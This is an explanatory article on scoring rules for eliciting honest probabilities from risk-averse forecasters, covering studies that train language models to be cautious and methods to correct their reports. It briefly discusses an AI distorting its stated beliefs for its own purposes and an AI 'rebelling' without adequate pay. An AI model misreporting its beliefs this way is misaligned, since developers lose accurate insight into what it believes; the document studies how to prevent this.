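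These results show that the models became cautious, but not that they acquired CARA utility. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reprints one of the medium-sized test questions. The model has $70,000 in the bank and can take either an 86% chance of winning $28,000 or a 78% chance of winning $890,000. It loses its $70,000 if the gamble fails. The second gamble is worth far more on average, but the target agent takes the first. With α = 0.01 and sums this large, the size of the prize hardly matters, so the agent minimises its chance of losing everything.

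A model could therefore answer this question correctly by following the rule "avoid the more likely loss". The benchmark has separate questions that test for excessive caution, and a model following this rule would fail them. But predicting a reported probability requires knowing how the model values differences of a few dollars, and the large gambles give little evidence about that.

The training gambles also state their odds, because the trainer has to know which probabilities the AI is using in order to reward the right choice. Forethought warns that an AI trained this way might be cautious when the odds are known, as in roulette, but not when they are unclear. Asking the AI for its own probability would help only if it answered honestly, and risk aversion makes an honest answer harder to get.

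Forethought's other main method avoids this problem. The developer pays the AI during ordinary training, using a logarithmic formula like the one in the investment example to convert each reward into a payment. The AI's expected utility then rises with its expected reward, so the trainer does not need to know any probabilities. If the reward were a quadratic score, an honest report would maximise both expected reward and expected utility. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Dhoot and colleagues tried this method.

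### Describing a cautious character

Dhoot and colleagues wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character, which they call constitutions, instead of training on gambles. A typical line is "I am risk-averse, not timid", and every description specifies CARA with α = 0.01. One copy of a model acted as a teacher, with the description in its prompt. A second copy answered open-ended questions on topics like personal finance and charity without seeing the description, and training moved its word probabilities towards the teacher's. The researchers left two-option menus with numerical odds out of the training so that they could use that format as a test.

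The experiment compared twelve descriptions on four models, two from the Qwen family and two from Gemma, with 9 to 31 billion parameters. All four models became cautious when the description was in the prompt. The two Gemma models kept nearly all their caution after training without the prompt, while the Qwen models kept much less. Statements about what the model is like worked better than instructions for particular situations, and adding worked examples usually made the results worse.

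Character training sometimes carried over to new formats better than direct training on gambles did. Dhoot and colleagues hid the decision inside a larger task, replaced numbers with words such as "likely", or had the model act through a software tool. Across these tests, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the target choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained with Zhang and colleagues' methods. On Gemma, Zhang and colleagues' methods did as well or better. The Qwen comparison somewhat favors character training because it uses the best of twelve character descriptions.

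One of the tests, which the researchers call a test of calibration, measures whether the model has learned the intended degree of caution. It uses gambles that an agent with α = 0.01 would only just accept. It does not measure whether stated probabilities match how often events happen. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question in this test. Anyone who assumed α = 0.01 when interpreting its reports would probably correct them too little.

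In both studies, the caution partly spread to goods other than the model's own money, including lives saved and money for a user. This complicates Forethought's proposal, which relies on the AI being cautious only about what it owns. The caution might also spread to points in a scoring rule, though neither study tested that.

As a side effect, the training also made all four of Dhoot and colleagues' models report a stronger preference for immediate rewards when asked about themselves. If that preference affected their choices too, the deferred bonuses that Thornley suggests for hard-to-evaluate work would be less effective. The models' general knowledge scores hardly changed.

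### What these models would report

If an AI had exactly the target utility function and valued the scoring rule's payments as it values other money, the CARA equation would give its reports. The table uses α = 0.01 per dollar and the quadratic rule. The last column shows how much the AI loses on average when its report is off by 0.1.

| Maximum payment | θ | Report for a belief of 0.75 | Report for a belief of 0.90 | Average cost of an error of 0.1 |
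|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.01 | 0.749 | 0.899 | 1 cent |
| $10 | 0.1 | 0.741 | 0.893 | 10 cents |
| $100 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.82 | $1 |
| $1,000 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.59 | $10 |

A developer could therefore remove nearly all of the distortion by paying a dollar or less, but the AI would then have very little reason to report accurately. Suppose that sounding confident is also worth one cent to the AI for every ten percentage points it adds to its report. Under the $1 rule, it would report a belief of 0.75 as about 0.80. Under the $100 rule, this incentive would raise its report by only about 0.0005, but risk aversion would pull the report down to 0.68. In this example, a payment of a few dollars would work better than either.

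The weak incentive matters less if the AI has no competing motives. Forethought points out that a utility function over money describes an agent's choices between gambles, not how hard it will work for an extra dollar. People often work less for a dollar when they are rich because effort is unpleasant, but developers may be able to train AIs to work equally hard for small and large amounts. Such an AI might give its full attention to a one-cent difference.

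Spreading the money over many questions also helps. Because a CARA agent ignores independent risks from other questions, an AI that can earn up to $1 on each of 1,000 unrelated questions reports 0.749 every time its belief is 0.75, even though up to $1,000 is at stake in total. If all the questions depend on the same fact, the payments rise and fall together and the report falls to 0.55. Picking one question at random and paying up to $1,000 for it also gives 0.55, because each report matters only if its question is picked, and then the full amount is at stake.

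A developer could also aim for less risk aversion. At α = 0.000001, a rule that pays up to $1,000 would leave the report at 0.75 to three decimal places, and one that pays up to $100,000 would lower it only to 0.741. But the developer would have to pay such an AI a much higher wage to keep it from rebelling.

Small payments may suit current models as well, because all four leading models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested became more cautious as the stakes rose. The researchers do not know why, but they suggest that the models may be imitating people, or that safety training makes them more careful when a decision has larger consequences. They also note that users often try a model on modest sums before trusting it with large ones. A model that reported its beliefs accurately in a one-dollar trial might report something quite different when a thousand dollars are at stake.

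Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Dhoot and colleagues report asking their models for probabilities before and after the training, so the figures in the table are predictions. The effect could be smaller than predicted if a model's caution does not extend to scoring-rule payments. It could be larger if the training also teaches a model that it is risk averse, because the model might then hedge its probabilities even when no payment depends on them, although CARA utility would give it no reason to.

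The effect might also depend on why the model chooses cautiously. Thornley suggests telling the model, during training, to choose the option that the target utility function ranks highest. An obedient model could learn to be cautious because it was told to, and would have no reason to distort its probabilities when told to report them honestly. A model that ignored such instructions and valued the money for its own purposes would have a reason to distort them, and developers would most need to know what that model believes.

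## Correcting for a known risk attitude

A forecaster with θ = 1 reports a belief of 0.75 as 0.68 under the quadratic rule. Someone who knows θ can either change the payments so that the forecaster reports 0.75, or keep the payments and calculate 0.75 from the reported 0.68.

### Paying the inverse utility

An agent maximises its expected score under a proper scoring rule by reporting honestly, so the payments should make the agent's utility, rather than its money, equal to the score. If u is the utility function and S is a proper score, the right payment is u⁻¹(S), the amount of money whose utility is S. According to Carvalho, Robert Winkler discussed this adjustment in 1969. Liu and Saona cite a general version that Fang and colleagues published in 2010.

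For a CARA agent, let s be the payment as a share of the maximum. Rescaling utility does not affect any choice, so we can let it run from 0 (no payment) to 1 (full payment):

(1 − e^(−θs))/(1 − e^(−θ)).

Setting this equal to S and solving for s gives

s = −(1/θ) ln[1 − (1 − e^(−θ))S].

This rule is proper because substituting the payment into the utility function gives S, whatever the report and the outcome. If S is the quadratic score, the agent's expected utility is 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)², which is highest only at r = p. The formula also works for risk seekers, with a negative θ. Forethought's cautious investment manager receives a payment of the same form, with the owner's profit in place of the score.

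Suppose θ = 1 and the maximum is $100. A report of 0.75 pays $89.80 if the event happens and $32.37 if it does not, compared with $93.75 and $43.75 under the ordinary quadratic rule. A report of 0.5 pays $64.26 whatever happens, down from $75. Hedging now pays little enough that an agent with belief 0.75 prefers to report truthfully, which it values as much as a certain $72.07. The corrected rule also costs less, because it never pays more than the ordinary one for the same report.

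Liu and Saona prove that a payment rule is proper for a CARA agent exactly when the utilities it produces form an ordinary proper score, so a designer who starts from ordinary scores misses no proper rules. Their version of Savage's picture uses a positive curve that bends downward instead of upward. The tangent to this curve at the report r has heights at probabilities 0 and 1 that equal e^(−θs) for the two outcomes.

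The correction covers curved utility only, so a forecaster who weights probabilities would still report her decision weights.

In a training pipeline, the developer can know the "utility function" exactly, because it is the function f that the pipeline applies to every reward. If f is increasing, supplying f⁻¹(S) as the reward instead of the proper score S makes honest reports optimal again, although removing f is usually easier. This correction doesn't work for clipping, which has no inverse because it gives many different scores the same value.

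### Misjudging the risk attitude

If the payments assume a coefficient θ̂ and the agent's true coefficient is θ, the best report satisfies

logit r + (θ − θ̂)[s(r, 1) − s(r, 0)] = logit p,

where s is the corrected payment. This is the earlier CARA equation with the error θ − θ̂ in place of θ. The table gives the report for a belief of 0.75.

| Assumed θ̂ | True θ = 0 | True θ = 1 | True θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
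| 0 (no correction) | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Overestimating risk aversion distorts reports more than underestimating it. When the true θ is 1, leaving the payments uncorrected lowers the report by 0.07, but correcting for θ = 2 raises it by 0.12. A risk-neutral model that would report 0.75 under the ordinary rule reports 0.87 under a rule built for θ = 1. Errors of this size are realistic because some models' measured risk attitudes shift with the stakes and with whom they are choosing for.

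### Paying for research

A forecaster who reports honestly may still have made no effort to learn anything. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) look for the proper rule that most rewards a forecaster for making the effort to refine a prior belief. Liu and Saona extend the problem to agents with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). In their version, an investor does not know what the research costs the analyst, so she wants a rule, with every payment between 0 and 1, under which the analyst would do the research even at a high cost.

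The best rule offers only two bets, one for reports below the prior and one for reports above it. If the prior is 0.5, the analyst gets the maximum payment if the outcome falls on the side he reported, and nothing otherwise. If the prior is 0.2 and θ = 1, a low report pays the maximum if the event does not happen and nothing if it does. A high report pays the maximum if the event happens and 64% of the maximum if it does not. The bets depend on the prior and on θ, but not on how informative the research is.

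In Liu and Saona's example, research moves the analyst's belief from 0.5 to either 0.75 or 0.25. At θ = ln 2 (about 0.69), he would give up as much as 26% of the maximum payment to do the research. A risk-neutral analyst would give up 25%, so a little risk aversion slightly strengthens the incentive, but the incentive falls towards zero as θ grows. The inverse-utility version of the quadratic score gives a much weaker incentive. At the same θ, the analyst would do the research only if it cost less than 7.4% of the maximum payment.

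The two-bet rule pays the same for 0.6 as for 0.9, so the investor cannot rely on the exact number. Applying the inverse-utility formula to a score that is nine-tenths the two-bet rule and one-tenth quadratic makes the honest report the only optimal one. The analyst would still give up nearly 25% of the maximum to do the research, but he would lose only a tenth as much from a small misreport as he would under the quadratic score.

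Transforming a rule that is optimal for risk-neutral analysts does not always produce the best rule for risk-averse ones. With a prior of 0.2 and θ = 1, Li and colleagues' transformed rule still makes honesty optimal, but it gives only a little over half as much incentive to acquire a small piece of information as Liu and Saona's rule. Liu and Saona's rule pays the analyst more even without research, and a better-paid CARA agent is willing to give up more money for the same gain in utility.

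### Working backwards from the report

The second approach keeps the payments unchanged and corrects the report instead. For a CARA agent under the quadratic score, the equation logit p = logit r + θ(2r − 1) converts the report r into the belief p. Chambers and colleagues give a formula for any number of outcomes, which multiplies each reported probability by exp(θS), where S is the score the report earns if that outcome occurs, and then rescales the results to sum to 1.

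Under the logarithmic score with θ = 1, the correction squares the reported probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. In the earlier example, where an investor picked the wrong project, this turns the reported success probabilities of 0.42 and 0.47 back into beliefs of 0.52 and 0.50, so the first project again has the higher probability of success.

A wrong θ does less harm when the developer uses it to correct the report than when she uses it to set the payments. If θ is 1 but she assumes 2, she reads the report of 0.68 as a belief of 0.81, whereas payments based on the same mistake would have led the model to report 0.87. She can also redo the calculation when she gets a better estimate. Until then, her uncertainty about θ leaves her uncertain about the belief. If θ could be anything from 0 to 0.4, a report of 0.72 could mean any belief from 0.72 to 0.75.

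Chambers and colleagues also describe a way to learn θ and the belief together. The forecaster states both, and a coin toss then selects one of two quadratic rules, 1 − (r − x)²/3 or 1 − 2(r − x)²/3. The experimenter calculates the best report under that rule for someone with the stated risk aversion and belief, and pays the forecaster as if she had made that report.

Lying cannot help her, because the truth already gets her the best report under either rule. With a single rule, though, some lies would cost nothing. A forecaster with θ = 1 and belief 0.75 would receive the same payments if she claimed to be risk neutral with a belief of 0.68. The second rule exposes the difference, because it doubles the stakes and therefore doubles θ. Her best reports are 0.68 under the first rule and 0.64 under the second, while a risk-neutral forecaster with belief 0.68 would report 0.68 under both. (A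 belief of exactly 0.5 reveals nothing about θ, but it needs no correction either.)

Few people know their own coefficient of risk aversion, so Chambers and colleagues suggest inferring it from choices between gambles. One could also ask for a plain report at each of the two scales and solve the two equations for θ and p, but this requires precise answers. If the forecaster rounded to the nearest 0.05, she would report 0.70 and 0.65, and the equations would give a belief of 0.79.

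### Measuring the distortion on known chances

Unlike the methods above, the procedure in *A truth serum for non-Bayesians* doesn't assume a particular utility function. The experimenter first asks the forecaster about events with known chances, such as a roll of two ten-sided dice landing between 01 and 75, and pays by the quadratic score. Plotting the reports against the true chances gives a curve for that person. The experimenter then asks about an event whose chance nobody knows, under the same score, and uses the curve to find which known chance led to the same report. Someone who reports 0.65 for a 75% roll of the dice and also for a rise in a share price must believe that the price has a 75% chance of rising.

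The inference works because equal reports lead to equal payments. The same combination of curved utility and probability weighting turned 0.75 into 0.65 for both the dice and the share price, so the experimenter does not have to know how much each contributed.

*Appendix D. Experimental Instructions of "A Truth-Serum for Non-Bayesians"*, by Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, describes an experiment in which each participant made 100 judgments about share prices and then 20 about dice. For each share price, they saw a graph from January to June of a past year and judged how likely the price was to end the year inside a coloured band. A table listed the scores for every report, up to 10,000 points. The instructions showed that if 35 of 100 statements are true, a judgment of 35% earns the highest total, but also told participants to choose whatever they liked best.

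Participants in one group could earn up to €20 for one of their 120 judgments, drawn at random. Those in two other groups could earn up to about 17 cents for each of the 120. (For one of these groups, the instructions used "number" instead of "probability judgment".) Under CARA, θ for each judgment is 120 times as large in the first group as in the others, so the correction should nearly vanish when every judgment is paid, but a distortion due to probability weighting would remain.

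The correction can also change whether a person's beliefs appear consistent. Suppose a forecaster with θ = 1 is certain that the final price will fall in one of three bands, and thinks the three are equally likely. Asked about each band separately, she reports 0.39 every time, and the three reports add up to 1.16. Her beliefs follow the rules of probability, but an economist who treated the reports as her beliefs might conclude that they don't. The correction does not force the sum to equal 1, so if corrected beliefs still fail to add up, risk attitude is not the reason.

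The method cannot recover a belief where the curve is flat. For people who weight probabilities pessimistically, the curve has a flat stretch at a report of 0.5, because the better-paid outcome changes there. The experiment's 93 participants answered exactly 0.5 for 15% of the dice questions, although that was the true chance in only 5% of them.

Kothiyal and colleagues remove the flat stretch by adding a constant to one of the payments. If the rule pays 2 − (1 − r)² when the event happens and 1 − r² when it does not, the event is always the better outcome, so the forecaster gives it the same weight whatever she reports. The pessimist with w(p) = p² and linear utility then reports 0.25 for a belief of 0.5 and 0.36 for a belief of 0.6, whereas under the ordinary rule she reported 0.5 for both. The new reports are further from her beliefs, but because they differ, the experimenter can work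 back from each report to the belief. The added payment also gives a forecaster with curved utility a stake in the event, which distorts her reports, but the same calculation corrects for this. The method requires a bounded score, so it does not work with the logarithmic score. Kothiyal and colleagues developed it theoretically and did not test it in an experiment.

In practice the correction can be tiny. Sonnemans and Offerman (2001), in *Is the quadratic scoring rule behaviorally incentive compatible?*, showed 21 people sequences of 20 coin tosses. Half the coins were fair, and the other half repeated their previous outcome 70% of the time. After each sequence, participants reported the probability that the coin was not fair. They then made nine choices among gambles with known chances and payoffs from the same quadratic rule. The researchers used these choices to draw each person's curve,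 and dropped three people whose curves fell in places.

The correction was five percentage points or less for 79% of the judgments, and it lowered the average report from 60.8% to 60.3%. The stakes probably explain much of the difference from the results in Burkina Faso, since a participant here could earn at most about 56 US cents per judgment.

### Recalibration removes a different error

By Bayes' rule, the average probability of a false coin in Sonnemans and Offerman's experiment should have been 45.9%. Participants overestimated it by about 15 points, and correcting for risk attitude removed almost none of that error. They apparently believed what they reported and were wrong, because they saw streaks where there were none.

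Ordinary recalibration, such as temperature scaling, would instead have fitted the same reports to outcomes. If events happen 46% of the time when someone says 61%, it replaces 61% with 46%. The result is a better forecast, but it no longer shows what the forecaster thought.

Suppose a model with θ = 1 believes its answers have a 0.9 chance of being correct, reports 0.82, and is right 70% of the time. Recalibration changes the report to 0.7, while risk correction changes it to 0.9. A doctor deciding whether to trust an answer needs the 0.7, but a developer who wants to predict the model's behavior or find out why it is overconfident needs the 0.9. If the developer applies risk correction and then recalibration, the change from 0.82 to 0.9 measures the effect of the risk attitude, and the change from 0.9 to 0.7 measures honest error. Reports and outcomes alone are not enough to separate the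 two effects, but questions with known chances can separate them, provided that the model believes those chances.

Risk correction also has an advantage over recalibration when answers are slow or expensive to check, because it doesn't need a record of right and wrong answers to similar questions. A developer could therefore apply the curve from the dice to forecasts about the next decade.

### Dice and urns for a language model

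The procedure is simple to apply to a language model in principle. The developer announces a quadratic score and its scale, then asks for the probability of drawing a red ball from an urn with 75 red balls out of 100, and repeats the question for other proportions. She then asks the questions she is interested in, using the same format and announcement, and uses the curve to find the urn probability that corresponds to each reported answer. Drawing a separate curve for every person is laborious, but a model can easily answer thousands of urn questions, so the developer can draw a new curve for each scale, system prompt and role.

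She should also ask the urn questions with no score announced. If the two curves coincide, the announcement has no effect on these reports, and any bend has some other cause, such as a habit of avoiding extreme numbers. Yamin and colleagues compared plain and scored prompts in this way for diagnoses, where there is no known probability against which to check whether either report was the model's belief.

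The procedure assumes that the forecaster believes the stated chances, which people do not always do. *Central tendency bias in belief elicitation* (Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which participants bid in an auction against a machine that bid at random within a known range, and were then paid for reporting their beliefs about its bids. The paper reports some evidence that individual reports reflected real beliefs that differed from the truth. If a person thinks a 75% chance is really 70%, the curve includes the resulting gap as an effect of her risk attitude, and the correction overshoots on all the other questions.

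A model might also suspect a trick in the question or make an arithmetic mistake. The developer can check for this by describing the same chance in several ways: drawing one of 75 red balls out of 100, rolling between 01 and 75 on percentile dice, or getting at least one head in two tosses of a fair coin. A model that believes all three descriptions should give the same answer each time. If its answers range from 0.70 to 0.75, no correction based on them can be more precise than that range.

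The correction also assumes that the distortion is the same for urns as for the questions of interest, which is harder to justify. In Burkina Faso, the distortion differed even between easy and hard dice questions. Applying the curve from the easy questions to the hard ones would estimate a belief of 0.75 as about 0.67.

The gap could be wider with a language model, because the answer to an urn question is in the prompt. A model can copy "75 out of 100" as 75% and still hedge when reporting its confidence in its own answer to a history question. Its curve on the urn questions would be straight, and the developer would wrongly conclude that its other reports need no correction.

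She can look for this by moving from urns towards the real questions in small steps. Sonnemans and Offerman's second experiment suggests one step. People saw up to 20 draws from each of a set of wheels of fortune, which were partly blue and partly yellow, with every proportion of blue equally likely. If 15 of 20 draws are blue, the chance that the next one is blue is 16/22, or about 0.73, but the model has to work that out from the draws. For a further step, the developer could tell the model that it answered 75 of 100 trivia questions correctly, pick one of those 100 answers at random without showing it, and ask how likely it is to be right. The chance is still known, but it concerns the model's own reliability. If the curve bends more at each step, a correction based on the urn questions is too small for the model's ordinary confidence reports.

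## Paying in chances of a fixed prize

Unlike the corrections in the previous section, the lottery method requires no knowledge of the forecaster's risk attitude. It offers one fixed prize, and the score determines the chance of winning it.

Suppose that instead of paying the analyst up to $100 depending on the quadratic score, the investor uses the score as the analyst's chance of winning $100. An analyst with belief 0.75 who reports 0.75 has a 93.75% chance of winning if the project succeeds and a 43.75% chance if it fails, or 81.25% overall. Reporting 0.5 gives a 75% chance either way, and reporting 0.7 gives 81% overall. When the score was a sum of money, a risk-averse analyst would accept lower average pay to bring the two possible payments closer together. Now the analyst gets either $100 or nothing, whatever the report, so there is no safer payment to choose. The report changes only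 the chance of winning, which is highest when it matches the analyst's belief.

### The proof

Let S be a proper score that always lies between 0 and 1. A forecaster with belief p who reports r wins with overall probability

P(r) = p S(r, 1) + (1 − p) S(r, 0).

Her expected utility is

P(r) u(prize) + [1 − P(r)] u(nothing) = u(nothing) + P(r) [u(prize) − u(nothing)].

If she prefers the prize to nothing, the last bracket is a positive number that does not depend on her report, so she chooses the report that maximises P(r). P(r) is her expected score, and the score is proper, so the best report is p. For the quadratic score, P(r) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)², so a report 0.1 away from p lowers her chance of winning by one percentage point. The curvature of u has no effect because only two values of u appear in the proof.

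Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance*, point out that any bounded proper score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, can be used as the probability of winning the prize. The logarithmic score is unsuitable because it has no lower limit.

Schlag and van der Weele (2013), in *Eliciting Probabilities, Means, Medians, Variances and Covariances without Assuming Risk Neutrality*, trace the idea to the statistician Cedric Smith, who in 1961 suggested paying people in lottery tickets. They report that Smith credited the idea to Savage, who later credited it to Smith. In 1987, Franklin Allen applied it to the probability of an event. Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, gave the method its current name and a simple procedure: draw a random number between 0 and 1, and award the prize if the forecaster's squared error is below it.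 They also extended the method to other quantities. For example, if the procedure uses the absolute error instead, a forecaster does best by reporting the median of her probability distribution for the quantity.

### Choosing between a bet and a lottery

In 2009 the economist Edi Karni proposed a version that works like a choice between two gambles. The forecaster states a probability r, and the experimenter draws a number q between 0 and 1. If q is below r, the forecaster gets a bet that pays the prize if the event happens. If q is above r, she gets a lottery that pays the same prize with probability q.

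A forecaster with belief 0.75 wants the bet when q is below 0.75 and the lottery when q is above it, and an honest report gets her exactly that. If she reports 0.5 and the experimenter draws 0.6, she receives a 60% lottery although she would rather have the bet, which she thinks has a 75% chance. Her overall chance of winning is

rp + (1 − r²)/2 = (1 + p²)/2 − (r − p)²/2,

or 78.1% for the truth and 75% for a report of 0.5. Karni's mechanism is therefore also a proper score paid in chances, with half the penalty of the quadratic score.

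### What both versions assume

Sandroni and Shmaya assume that the forecaster has a probability for the event and prefers a higher overall chance of the better prize to a lower one. She need not maximize expected utility. A forecaster who weights probabilities still reports honestly if she applies the weighting to her overall chance of winning, because a higher chance always gets a higher weight. The pessimist with w(p) = p², who reported a belief of 0.75 as 0.56 when paid in money, would report 0.75 when paid in chances of the prize.

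The word "overall" matters because the forecaster has to combine her uncertainty about the event with the chance in the draw. Suppose she instead treats each winning chance s as √s, so that 44% counts as 66%, and then averages over whether the event happens. She maximises p√S(r, 1) + (1 − p)√S(r, 0) and reports 0.69, just like the square-root agent paid in money.

The lottery also doesn't help a forecaster who has no single probability in mind. An agent that considers anything from 0.6 to 0.8 possible, and judges each report by its worst case, still reports 0.6. For the lottery to work, the prize must be worth the same to the forecaster whether or not the event happens.

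### The limit of fixed payments

Schlag and van der Weele prove that no payment rule without a random draw makes honesty optimal for every utility function. The experimenter knows neither the belief nor the utility function and learns only whether the event happened.

In 2011, Nicolas Lambert studied which mechanisms work for broad classes of risk preferences. According to Liu and Saona's summary, he found that fixed payments can generally reveal only whether the event is more likely than not, while a random draw between fixed prizes can reveal its exact probability.

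Liu and Saona prove almost the same limit for rules that keep every CARA agent honest. Their proof starts with an extremely risk-averse agent, who cares almost entirely about the lower of the two possible payments. If one report had a higher minimum payment than the others, this agent would choose it whatever the agent believed. All reports strictly between 0 and 1 must therefore have the same minimum payment.

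Next, take two reports that pay the minimum in the same outcome. They must also pay the same amount in the other outcome, since otherwise everyone would prefer the more generous one. At most two pairs of payments remain, one with the minimum if the event happens and one with the minimum if it does not. The extremely risk-averse agent picks whichever pair makes the minimum less likely, so it switches between them at a belief of 0.5. Honesty then requires every other CARA agent to switch there too, which is possible only if the two higher payments are equal. Reports of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9 must all earn the same. (The payments could also ignore the report completely, which reveals even less.)

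A lottery avoids this limit because the chance of winning can vary smoothly with the report while the payments themselves take only two values.

### Lotteries compared with money

In an early study from 1999, Reinhard Selten, Abdolkarim Sadrieh and Klaus Abbink reported that people were even further from risk neutrality when they earned lottery tickets than when they earned money. That study was about risky choices in general, and Hossain and Okui ran experiments partly to check whether the problem also affects scoring rules.

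In the main experiment, 153 students at Hokkaido University saw how many balls of each colour were in urns of 100 and reported the probability of drawing a particular colour at random. After ten practice rounds, each student answered one question for a quadratic payment in money and one for a lottery with the same average payment. The typical (root-mean-square) error was 10.3 percentage points with the lottery and 13.0 with money, according to Hossain and Okui's working paper. More risk-averse students moved their reports closer to 50% when paid in money, but not when paid with a lottery. The abstract of the published article, *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013), also reports more accurate predictions under the lottery.

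In a second experiment, which served as a check, sixty-two students in Hong Kong predicted a company's earnings from ten analysts' forecasts. In theory, risk aversion should not distort this kind of prediction even under the quadratic rule, because the possible errors are symmetric. As expected, the two payment methods gave nearly the same accuracy.

There are two reasons for caution about the main result. Each student learned both rules before answering, which may have hinted at the purpose of the study. The researchers also left out about a tenth of the answers. They excluded the least accurate 5%, as well as answers that were off by more than 20 points unless the report lay between the true chance and 50% (Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh, 2020, *Replication*).

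Erkal and colleagues repeated the experiment with 120 participants in Melbourne, excluded nobody, and compared people who had seen only one of the rules. Each person answered five questions about urns with 10 to 90 red balls out of 100. The lottery gave them a chance of winning 20 Australian dollars, while the money rule paid them up to that amount. On the questions where the chance was not 50%, risk-averse participants had an average error of 9 points with the lottery and 15 with money. Risk-neutral participants had average errors of 12 and 10 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and risk seekers averaged 11 points under both rules. The results for the first two groups match the theory. The theory also predicts that risk seekers make larger errors with money. The study did not find this, but it had only 17 risk seekers.

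*Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries* (Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout, 2012) also found that lottery payments made people report as if their utility were linear.

### When people see their chances of winning

These experiments show that paying with a lottery can distort reports less than paying with money, but not that the lottery's incentives make people honest. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested whether they do in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, by keeping the lottery the same and varying how much people knew about it.

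Their participants, students in Pittsburgh, learned that a computer would select a red urn with a stated chance, such as 8 in 10, and a blue urn otherwise. In each of ten rounds, they first reported the probability that the urn was red. Everyone read that an accurate answer gave the best chance of winning the $8 prize. Some participants also saw the exact winning chances for every possible report, and some of these had a calculator that combined those chances into an overall chance of winning. Others read only a short description of the random draws, or nothing further. Each version had about 60 participants.

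| What participants knew about the lottery | Misreports, all questions | Misreports when the stated chance was not 50% | Reports moved towards 50%, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All winning chances | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| All winning chances, with a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| Description of the draws | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| Only that accuracy is best | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

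Participants who knew exactly how the lottery rewarded honesty misreported the most. Their misreports were off by 17 points on average, too much to be rounding errors. In another version, participants started without the numbers but saw after each round what chance of winning their answers had earned. The rate of misreporting rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

The effect can change a study's conclusion. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, in which people add numbers in groups of four and estimate their chance of coming first. When participants weren't shown their chances of winning the prize, men rated their chance of coming first 15 points higher than women who performed equally well. When they were shown these chances, the gap was 4 points, too small to distinguish from zero, because the men's reports had moved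 towards the middle.

Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025) reanalysed the original laboratory data in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* and confirmed the pull towards 50%. Karni's version may have a similar problem. In *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, Sun (2022) found that revealing the incentives of a mechanism of this type also increased misreporting, apparently because people misunderstood them.

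### Why the information backfired

Confusion about the question cannot explain the difference, since most people answered correctly when they did not see the numbers. Ordinary risk aversion is also a poor explanation, because it should not matter under a lottery, and participants' choices between gambles and sure amounts did not predict who misreported.

A better explanation is that people did not combine the two chances into an overall chance of winning. Someone who knows that the red urn has an 80% chance but reports 70% lowers her chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, and raises it from 36% to 51% if it is blue. This lowers her overall chance from 84% to 83%, but if she doesn't weight the two changes on the screen by their probabilities, the 15-point gain looks better than the 5-point loss. The calculator worked out the overall chance for people, and with it their misreports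 no longer leaned towards 50%.

But many misreports remained. Danz and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the misreports on uneven chances came from failing to combine the chances, and a little over a third from something else about the incentives. The rest would have happened even without the numbers. The first estimate may be too low, because the calculator seemed to help mainly people who did well on a test of reflective thinking.

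Some people may simply like a decent chance of winning in either case. One participant wrote that a report of 50% guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize, and mostly reported 50%. In a separate test, 162 people chose among eleven pairs of lottery tickets without any mention of beliefs. Each pair had a red and a blue ticket, with the same winning chances as in the main experiment, and the red ticket had a 20% or 30% chance of being the one that counted. Most people did not choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning. With red at 20%, half of them chose a pair whose two tickets had more similar chances. This preference costs little, since a report that is off by 10 points lowers the chance of winning the $8 prize by one percentage point, which is worth 8 cents.

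The error rate without the numbers was low partly because the correct answer was on the screen and people had little reason to do anything but copy it. But the same effect appeared on harder questions, where participants had to update the probability after seeing balls drawn from the urn. When the correct answer was neither close to 50% nor certain, they answered exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases with the winning chances on display and in 2.9% without them.

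The experiments' results conflict less than they first appear to, because the experiments made different comparisons. Hossain and Okui, and Erkal and colleagues, compared a lottery with money and found that the lottery removed an extra distortion among risk-averse people. Danz and colleagues compared giving people details of the lottery with withholding them, and found a distortion that the lottery did not remove. Even in Melbourne, people who saw the exact chances still missed them by about 10 points under the lottery.

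It is less clear whether lotteries are worth the added complexity for people. When Danz and colleagues paid people money under the quadratic rule in an online version of their experiment, 39.2% of reports were false with full information and 25.6% without, close to the results for the lottery. A later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports. One remedy they proposed in the earlier paper is to ask coarser questions, such as whether a belief is above or below 30%, with larger penalties.

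### Zero-or-one rewards in training

A training program can compute the quadratic score of a confidence report, then give a reward of 1 with probability equal to the score and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm averages over the results, so the method doesn't depend on understanding the lottery. The average reward equals the score, so an honest, calibrated report is still best.

The benefit is protection against later steps in the pipeline. If the pipeline passes each reward B through a function f, the result is

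f(B) = f(0) + [f(1) − f(0)]B,

because B is always 0 or 1. This is a straight line in B, whatever the shape of f. As long as f(1) is larger than f(0), no such step can change which report is best. A model that is right 75% of the time would learn to say 69% if the pipeline took the square root of the quadratic score, but 75% if it took the square root of the zero-or-one reward.

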